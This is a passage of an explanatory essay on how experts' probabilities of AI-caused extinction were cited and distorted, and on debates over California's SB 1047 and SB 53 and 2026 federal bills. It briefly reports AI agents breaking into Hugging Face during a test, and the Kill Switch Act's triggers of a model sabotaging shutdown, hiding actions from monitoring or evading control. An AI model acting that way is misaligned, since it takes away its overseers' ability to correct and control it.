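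Across all three wordings, 1,489 people answered, and 51 percent of them gave a probability of at least 10 percent. More than three years after Harris and Raskin showed their slide, its proportion had become a fair summary of the whole sample. However, the outcome respondents were asked about still included disempowerment, and their answers were already 21 months old.

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI, Bourgon's organization, cited the AI Impacts surveys on *The Impact*, a program on Washington State's public affairs channel, TVW. He said the median view was "something like a 10% chance" that AI "kills us all if we keep building it".

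Scher's 10 percent matches the answer to the general question in the survey published that September, but in the 2023 survey it matches only the answer to the control wording. The rest of Scher's sentence doesn't match any of the questions. Respondents were estimating the chance of extinction *or* severe disempowerment, and extinction alone can't be more likely than the two together, so 10 percent is too high as a summary of their views on extinction. None of the questions included the condition "if we keep building it" either. Some respondents, like Meindertsma, may have allowed for governments stepping in, which would make Scher's figure too low. The published answers don't show which effect is larger.

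Hanania uses the same results differently in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He notes that a quarter of respondents in the newer survey said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. He takes this to mean that "the field can't agree on anything", so a non-expert has little reason to trust its median. One of his readers replied that a 2 percent risk and a 17 percent risk would justify much the same policy, because in either case people should try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

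The Czech technology site SMARTmania used the AI Impacts survey to check a campaign by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that had published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin flip. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the odds at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledged that it had found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. By contrast, Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

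Campaigners can avoid some of these problems by printing what a person said in full. The campaign group ControlAI's page of dated quotations, *AI Industry Leaders*, includes an exchange from March 2025 between Musk and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked over what time frame, Musk said five to ten years. Readers can see that Cruz chose the outcome and had to ask for the time span. Musk specified neither an outcome nor a time span in his remark in Riyadh five months earlier. The full exchange is harder to fit on a slide, and it records only one man's opinion.

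### Complaints about the survey, and Grace's replies

Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. When people answer on that assumption, he argued, almost any result can support an alarming conclusion. This objection to the assumption applies to the broader question about good and bad outcomes, but not to the three wordings of the extinction question, which ask about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" without requiring respondents to assume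 that such machines will ever exist.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also thought vague talk of extinction obscured more urgent problems. Grace replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers considered the danger real, and that there should be at least one survey on the question.

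Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation because she rarely answers strangers who email her asking for more work, and she suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a different possibility, that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers may expect powerful AI sooner without necessarily expecting it to be dangerous.

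In *FAQ*, a set of replies from October 2025, Grace argues that the survey's respondents weren't unusually worried. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as respondents overall. This is her best evidence, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it.

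It doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who don't respond because they dislike the questions. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thought they might make up 10 percent of non-respondents. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents think like the people who replied, then the survey is missing 8.5 zeros for every 100 people invited, and the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts collected. According to Grace, the answer at that point in the 2023 data was still 5 percent.

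Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to keep the sample from being skewed.

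Grace's replies support a narrower claim than the one campaigners make. She defends the finding that the median researcher in 2023 saw at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but she doesn't claim that researchers know the true probability. She writes that their guesses are a reason for urgent, dedicated analysis more than for "acting on the exact numbers". Dietterich similarly calls for money to assess each risk carefully. They disagree about whether publishing the guesses in the meantime helps. Grace thinks it does, because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the survey showed this was false.

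### Letters without a number

The best-known open letters on AI risk contain no probabilities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" but no estimate of how likely that loss was. In an October 2025 statement, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Neither that statement nor "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, contains a risk figure.

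The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, is the shortest of these appeals and has probably been the most influential. Its single 22-word sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei signed it. Pollsters have since asked the public whether they agree with it, and the president of the European Commission has quoted it in a speech.

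The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it intended a succinct statement to make this easier. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to present a long menu of policies because that would dilute the message. His objection also applies to a probability. Hinton and Amodei have given figures ranging from 10 percent to more than 50 percent. A single figure in the letter would have put off everyone who thought it too high or too low, and a range wide enough for all of them would have given readers very little information.

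A sentence like this is also hard to misquote. Reporters could print all of it in less space than they would need to describe one of the AI Impacts questions properly, so they didn't have to shorten the description of the outcome. Because the statement gave no probability, reporters could not confuse a mean with a median, and opponents could not dismiss it by asking where the number came from.

Bengio made a similar argument before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, he said that nobody can predict the future and that researchers disagree about which scenario, wonderful or terrible, will come true. He said governments should therefore pay for research to "see through this fog better" and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases. Bengio treats the experts' disagreement as a reason for caution, whereas Hanania treats it as a reason to discount their estimates.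 Bengio's argument requires only that catastrophe be a serious possibility, so it would hold even if every published risk figure were wrong.

But because the sentence gives no number, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50 percent, and the two may want very different laws. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives a rough idea of how seriously to take the danger, but governments spend very different amounts on those two threats, so "a global priority" doesn't commit a legislator to much. Anyone who asks how likely extinction is will have to look elsewhere, and the AI Impacts surveys are an obvious source.

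### An estimate with an expiry date

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the security risks of advanced AI. It recommended emergency measures, including legal limits on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Gladstone had also privately asked technical staff at frontier laboratories for risk estimates. According to CNN, their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

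An effect can be global and irreversible without causing human extinction. Examples might include the worldwide release of an engineered virus or the theft of a dangerous model that nobody could then retrieve. News coverage of the report focused on its warning of an "extinction-level" threat, so readers could easily have mistaken the percentages for probabilities of extinction.

Even for this broader outcome, the estimates were very high for a single year. Hinton's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year. If the risk stayed the same each year, Gladstone's lowest figure would mean a 34 percent risk over ten years, and its highest would mean 89 percent.

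The year ended without any obvious global and irreversible disaster, although the effects of a theft, for example, might not show until later. This is weak evidence against the estimates, though opponents could call it a failed prediction. A 4 percent chance of disaster means a 96 percent chance of a year without one, and a 20 percent chance means an 80 percent chance. A reader who found the two estimates equally believable in January should have favored the lower one in December by odds of only 96 to 80, or 6 to 5. Ten such years would bring the odds to about 6 to 1.

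The date matters more to a legislature, because a bill introduced in 2025 can't reduce the risk in 2024. Lawmakers would have needed a new figure, ideally from the same people answering the same question. AI Impacts can come close to that by sending nearly identical questions to a similar group of researchers every year or two. Gladstone's respondents answered privately, so nobody outside the firm could ask them again.

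## The fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024, a month before Gladstone published its report, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required companies to test their largest AI models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and to take precautions if they found it. It didn't depend on any estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. The Legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before the veto, members of Congress, trade associations and academics called the dangers it addressed hypothetical, theoretical or unscientific.

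Critics of SB 1047 had some reason to suspect that fear of extinction lay behind the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* quotes a *New York Times* account that says Wiener got the idea after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. One of the bill's three co-sponsors was the Action Fund of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 22-word statement on extinction. The others were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action, which objected to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's hold on the AI market.

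### Duties, thresholds and harms

Wiener changed the bill several times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes the March 20 version, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any other model likely to perform about as well. Wiener put the largest existing models at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the bill targeted models that nobody had yet released. By June the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, a sum that would rise with inflation.

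Under the March version, a developer first had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that a planned model would have a "hazardous capability". If it couldn't, it had to protect the model from theft, build in a shutdown mechanism, and write a safety protocol before training began. After training, it had to test the model. It could release a model with dangerous abilities if it added safeguards, but not while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The state attorney general could sue, and a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

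A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause one of four kinds of harm that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other threat of comparable severity.

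By August the bill required less of developers. They would have had to take "reasonable care" and be able to shut down their models, but only the copies in their possession. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

None of these duties required a developer to estimate the probability of extinction. A developer would have had to judge how likely some harms were, because that partly determines whether a risk is unreasonable, but only for one model and a few kinds of harm, using test results. Ng and Bourgon, whose estimates of the probability of extinction differed at least a millionfold, could have run the same test on the same model and agreed about the result. The clause on autonomous crime, which came closest to covering loss of control, set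 its threshold in dollars.

### Extinction enters the record

Supporters of the bill raised the risk of extinction early but gave no probability. In its staff analysis for the April 2 hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called regulation "especially urgent with regard to the existential risks" that many people saw in AI, and reproduced the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. The center quoted the statement again in its argument for the bill.

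Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said otherwise, and quoted the extinction statement again. Their reply was a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody serious was worried, but it didn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, which the bill would have required developers to find out. It also tied a bill about weapons and cyberattacks to a much larger claim about extinction.

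By June, the bill's supporters were talking about more immediate dangers. Wiener told an Assembly committee that developers would look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action spoke of an AI system that could take down the state's electric grid or cause another pandemic. He said current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might.

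Jacqui Irwin, a member of the committee, asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were known. Wiener answered that lawmakers had waited for harm on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the consequences. He didn't cite an expert's probability of catastrophe. The useful numbers that day were about the cost of testing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and took no position on the bill, said testing took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. That would be less than a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run.

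The opponents who testified mostly argued about whether the rules were workable for companies. One, from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, said an arsonist could use a forecast that helps prevent wildfires to pick the driest day, and feared being liable for the fire. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the liability, the shutdown requirement and the regulatory uncertainty. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said nobody had told her directly that they disputed the definition of critical harm.

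### The letters of August 2024

In August, as the bill neared a final vote, the argument moved to open letters. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm where Casado is a partner, told Wiener on August 2 that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Four days later, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published a commentary in *Fortune*. According to CalChamber, she called the bill "well-meaning" but warned that it would punish developers for uses of their models that they couldn't foresee. She was especially worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared the original developer might switch it off, and that universities would lose the models they use for teaching.

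Neither Li's argument nor the firm's depends on how likely extinction is. In a statement the same week, researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California attacked the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". This came closer to challenging the risk figures, although the bill didn't rest on forecasts of extinction.

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could lead to mass casualties. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature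 to support legal duties, that the bill would discourage open-source releases, and that companies might leave the state.

Lofgren used "existential" for all the dangers in the bill and did not quote a risk figure to rebut. The word doesn't fit a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, but her point about evidence doesn't depend on it. In 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty attack that a language model had made possible, so she was right on the evidence of past cases. She did not say in her letter how a legislature should deal with a harm that it wants to prevent before it happens for the first time.

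Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem the same day in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They wrote that the risks were uncertain in nature and timing but "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and ordinary precautions. They didn't say how probable the risks were. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it required no license and let companies assess their own risks.

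They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for preventing them. But a company that is certain its model is harmless could still reasonably object, because it would have to pay for tests and lawyers and might worry that a court would disagree. The argument works better against companies that had already promised to do such tests, as several had at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

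In his August 11 reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about *Terminator*. Whatever the debate about existential risks, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He instead named new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids and banks, harms he described as catastrophic but "not necessarily existential". As evidence he cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had identified weapons as a possible danger of their own models, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. He also listed nine other bills before the Legislature on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, since California usually considers such measures one at a time.

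His description of the bill was accurate, but the staff analysis and his own co-sponsor's statement had presented it partly as a response to extinction risk. Opponents could therefore believe that the bill's text was about weapons but served a different purpose.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. They criticized it for concentrating on the most extreme risks imaginable, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and signed the letter, said in a statement reprinted in Opportunity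 Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* that the bill would be ineffective and would punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses.

Lofgren's own wording soon changed. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed that month's amendments but still opposed the bill, now complaining of "speculative misuse" rather than existential risks. They also argued that the bill would do little to keep weapons out of anyone's hands, because Californians could download an open-source model released in another state. This stronger argument doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. They thought the federal government should control the physical tools needed to make weapons.

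Encode Justice replied to the House Democrats that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi mentioned a study in which researchers had modified GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking abilities. He also said AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. His letter cited polls in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill and 86% of voters nationally believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but neither figure is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

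Industry groups kept responding to an argument about extinction. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and quoted a study that found language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they can't learn independently or acquire new skills. Even if the study is right, such a model might still help a person make a weapon using information from its training data.

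None of the August letters from Lofgren, Wiener, Bengio's group or Encode contains a risk figure. But supporters had raised extinction on the record in the spring, and opponents kept bringing it up after Wiener tried to narrow the debate, so omitting the figures didn't protect the bill from the charge that the harms it addressed were speculative. Risk figures published elsewhere may still have influenced how people saw the bill. Hinton's estimates were widely known, and a reader who saw his name under a letter about cyberattacks might have thought of them.

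### Newsom's reasons

The bill advanced through the Legislature despite criticism that the harms it addressed were speculative. By August 11, it had passed five committees and one floor vote, by wide margins according to Wiener. Both chambers then approved it with strong majorities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*. Elon Musk supported it, calling it a "tough call", according to KQED.

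In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

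Newsom's first objection, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, is a reason to regulate more models, which is in tension with his worry about holding back innovation. His second, that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used, has some force for a weather-forecasting system but less for a general-purpose model, which can both draft an email and explain a pathogen. Regulators who looked only at the setting would miss the model's other abilities.

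Newsom didn't say exactly what a trajectory analysis was, but the phrase suggests a study of how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and what dangers come with them. A risk figure from a survey could not have met that demand, because it shows what researchers believe about AI and Newsom wanted evidence about the systems themselves. The tests in SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence, so his demand could also have been an argument for signing the bill.

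Newsom rejected the view that the harms were too speculative to justify any action. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, found that hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make developers of the largest models adopt such protocols.

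### What might explain the veto

Newsom opens his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Trade associations had spent weeks warning him about the bill's effect on those companies. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), software and consumer technology groups said the bill would undermine innovation and hurt the state's economy. If Painter's estimate was right, the tests would cost little compared with the model. Wiener thought the real objection was to liability, whose cost is harder to estimate because nobody knew what a court would count as reasonable care. Newsom had an obvious economic reason to side with the companies, but his message doesn't mention liability or the cost of compliance.

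It also does not mention open-source software, which was at the center of Li's commentary and a large part of Lofgren's first letter. Wiener had already compromised on this by making any other developer who spent more than $10 million adapting an open-source model responsible for its safety. There is one piece of indirect evidence that the concern still mattered. When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with Li and other researchers on guardrails for AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was one of the bill's best-known critics, though her standing in the field would also explain the choice.

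Lobbying helped spread arguments against the bill, including some that were wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed the shutdown rule, how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, and which developers the bill covered. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, traced how the claims spread. Pelosi cited Li and the House members approvingly, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter against the bill. On August 29, CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, cited the same politicians. This could look like growing agreement to the governor, though much of it was repetition. None of this shows which letters he read or whether they changed his mind.

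Some of the wording in Newsom's veto message resembles earlier letters about the bill. Lofgren had written on August 7 that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had also anticipated his point about small models, telling the Senate in April that they could be riskier than large ones and asking the state to let the institute finish its work first. Newsom's staff may have borrowed from these letters, or he may have reached the same conclusions himself and found the language convenient.

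The charge that the bill targeted speculative harms is the one most clearly reflected in Newsom's veto message, which calls for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praises other bills that dealt with "specific, known risks". Lofgren welcomed the veto on similar grounds, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". But a governor who vetoes a bill to protect an industry also has good reason to say that he is waiting for evidence. The message shows that Newsom considered this a respectable reason to give in public, but not that he would have signed the same bill if its supporters had never mentioned extinction. He might still have vetoed it to protect the companies.

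### From the veto to SB 53

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models produced the analysis that Newsom had asked for and published its report in 2025. The group didn't limit evidence to past harms. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This argument answered the strict version of Lofgren's objection, and it came from a group that Newsom had set up and Li helped to lead.

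Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, said the amendments required the largest AI companies to be more open about safety, on the principle of "trust but verify". It stressed that the bill would write into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Newsom signed SB 53 in autumn 2025.

SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harms from their AI systems (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53, the later law, mainly requires companies to disclose how they handle such risks. It is much less strict, because a company can comply with a disclosure rule and still release a model that its critics consider reckless.

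Newsom signed SB 53 even though it covered nearly the same dangers as SB 1047. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with making weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. By the standard Lofgren used in 2024, these harms were still mostly speculative, and a model evading control sounds more like science fiction than anything in her letter.

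Supporters presented SB 53 differently from SB 1047. Wiener's critics had said in 2024 that safety rules would slow innovation. Mike Kubzansky of the philanthropic group Omidyar Network said in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. In the same statement, Jessica Newman, an AI security researcher at Berkeley, said the law would produce public information that could reveal threats in time. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund among the co-sponsors. Industry was less hostile than in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

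The shift from talk of extinction to talk of transparency may help explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. But the second bill also imposed lighter duties, which would have made it easier to sign however its supporters described it. By then Newsom had his expert report and could say that he had waited for evidence. Companies had had another year to get used to publishing safety policies, and the models had become more capable. No one can tell how much each of these changes mattered from one veto and one signature by the same governor.

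The comparison says even less about risk figures, because neither bill relied on one.

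## The Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026 and the response of lawmakers

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned on X that AI could cause human extinction, and one of them gave a figure for the risk. Members of Congress began reacting within a day. By early December Congress had passed no law in response, and the two bills most often linked to the warning were both under way before either man posted.

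### Tuesday, September 8

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computationally intensive stage of building a model. He announced his resignation after four months at Anthropic. Employees had to stay six months to receive any stock, so he left with none, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

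Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he didn't give a probability. He said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted their fear in private. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he wanted rival laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

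A few hours later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10 percent "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* prints his reply. Hubinger was giving his personal view, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from existing models was low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help.

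The two warnings cover different periods. "By the end of the decade" meant within about four years, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years would come to about 4 percent over four. Press reports often conflated the two warnings, and some made worse errors. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* joined two of Hubinger's sentences in a way that made the 10 percent seem to be the chance that researchers *believe* AI could kill everyone.

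The 110 million views that Axios reported were for Coxon's post, so they measure how far a warning without a probability spread. Axios thought that Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive. It may have, but the number in his reply was not necessarily the reason, because the reply also contained a confirmation from a senior insider and an admission that there was no plan. The summary at the top of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions the confirmation and the missing plan but leaves out the number.

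### What members of Congress said that week

On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, on the television program *The View*, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

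These statements committed nobody to a particular law. In the remarks quoted in the two articles, no member of Congress repeats Hubinger's 10 percent figure. Members may have had it in mind, though, since both articles present the calls for action as a response to the two researchers.

Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other Democratic senator, made a more definite proposal, a bipartisan select committee on AI. It would have given Congress a place to study AI without restraining any company. Representative Ted Lieu of California had privately suggested the same thing to House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought the idea had a decent chance, although some members complained that the committee would intrude on existing committees' work. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create it if his party won the November election.

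Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill about data centers and announced no broader bill. Many Democrats were also prepared to wait. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress", which would not meet until January 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong.

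### The two bills that came first

Lieu used the week to promote his AI Kill Switch Act. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That was nearly seven weeks before Coxon resigned and two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

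The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after certain events, without having to estimate the probability of extinction first. The events listed in Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct.

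The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that came just before it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had also announced a "forthcoming" bill on September 3, before the warnings. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

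The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites as reasons for acting the summer's hacking incidents, the use of AI to create new viruses, and past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. It does not quote a risk figure, although Sanders had cited Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in April. Opponents also responded before Hubinger gave his number. The same day, ITIF (2026), the think tank where Omaar worked when she addressed Schumer's forum, called the ban "a profound mistake" that would give up both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

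### From the closed briefing to the full bill

The day after Coxon resigned, Axios reported that Sanders would hold a private briefing for senators of both parties. He already had three speakers, so he may have been planning it before the resignation. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. They were to have one hour on September 16, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

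The briefing went ahead behind closed doors, so there is no public transcript showing whether any senator heard a percentage. Two of the invited speakers were known for their percentages. In its preview, the news site Common Dreams, which called the event a hearing, repeated Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate. It also reported that Cotra had once estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040. Cotra's figure could be mistaken for an estimate of risk, but people might hand over such decisions willingly and without disaster.

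Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on September 23. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), wrongly gave September 3, the day the two men announced the bill, as the date of introduction.

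The bill's tests for superintelligence include whether a system matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the March 2024 version of SB 1047. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

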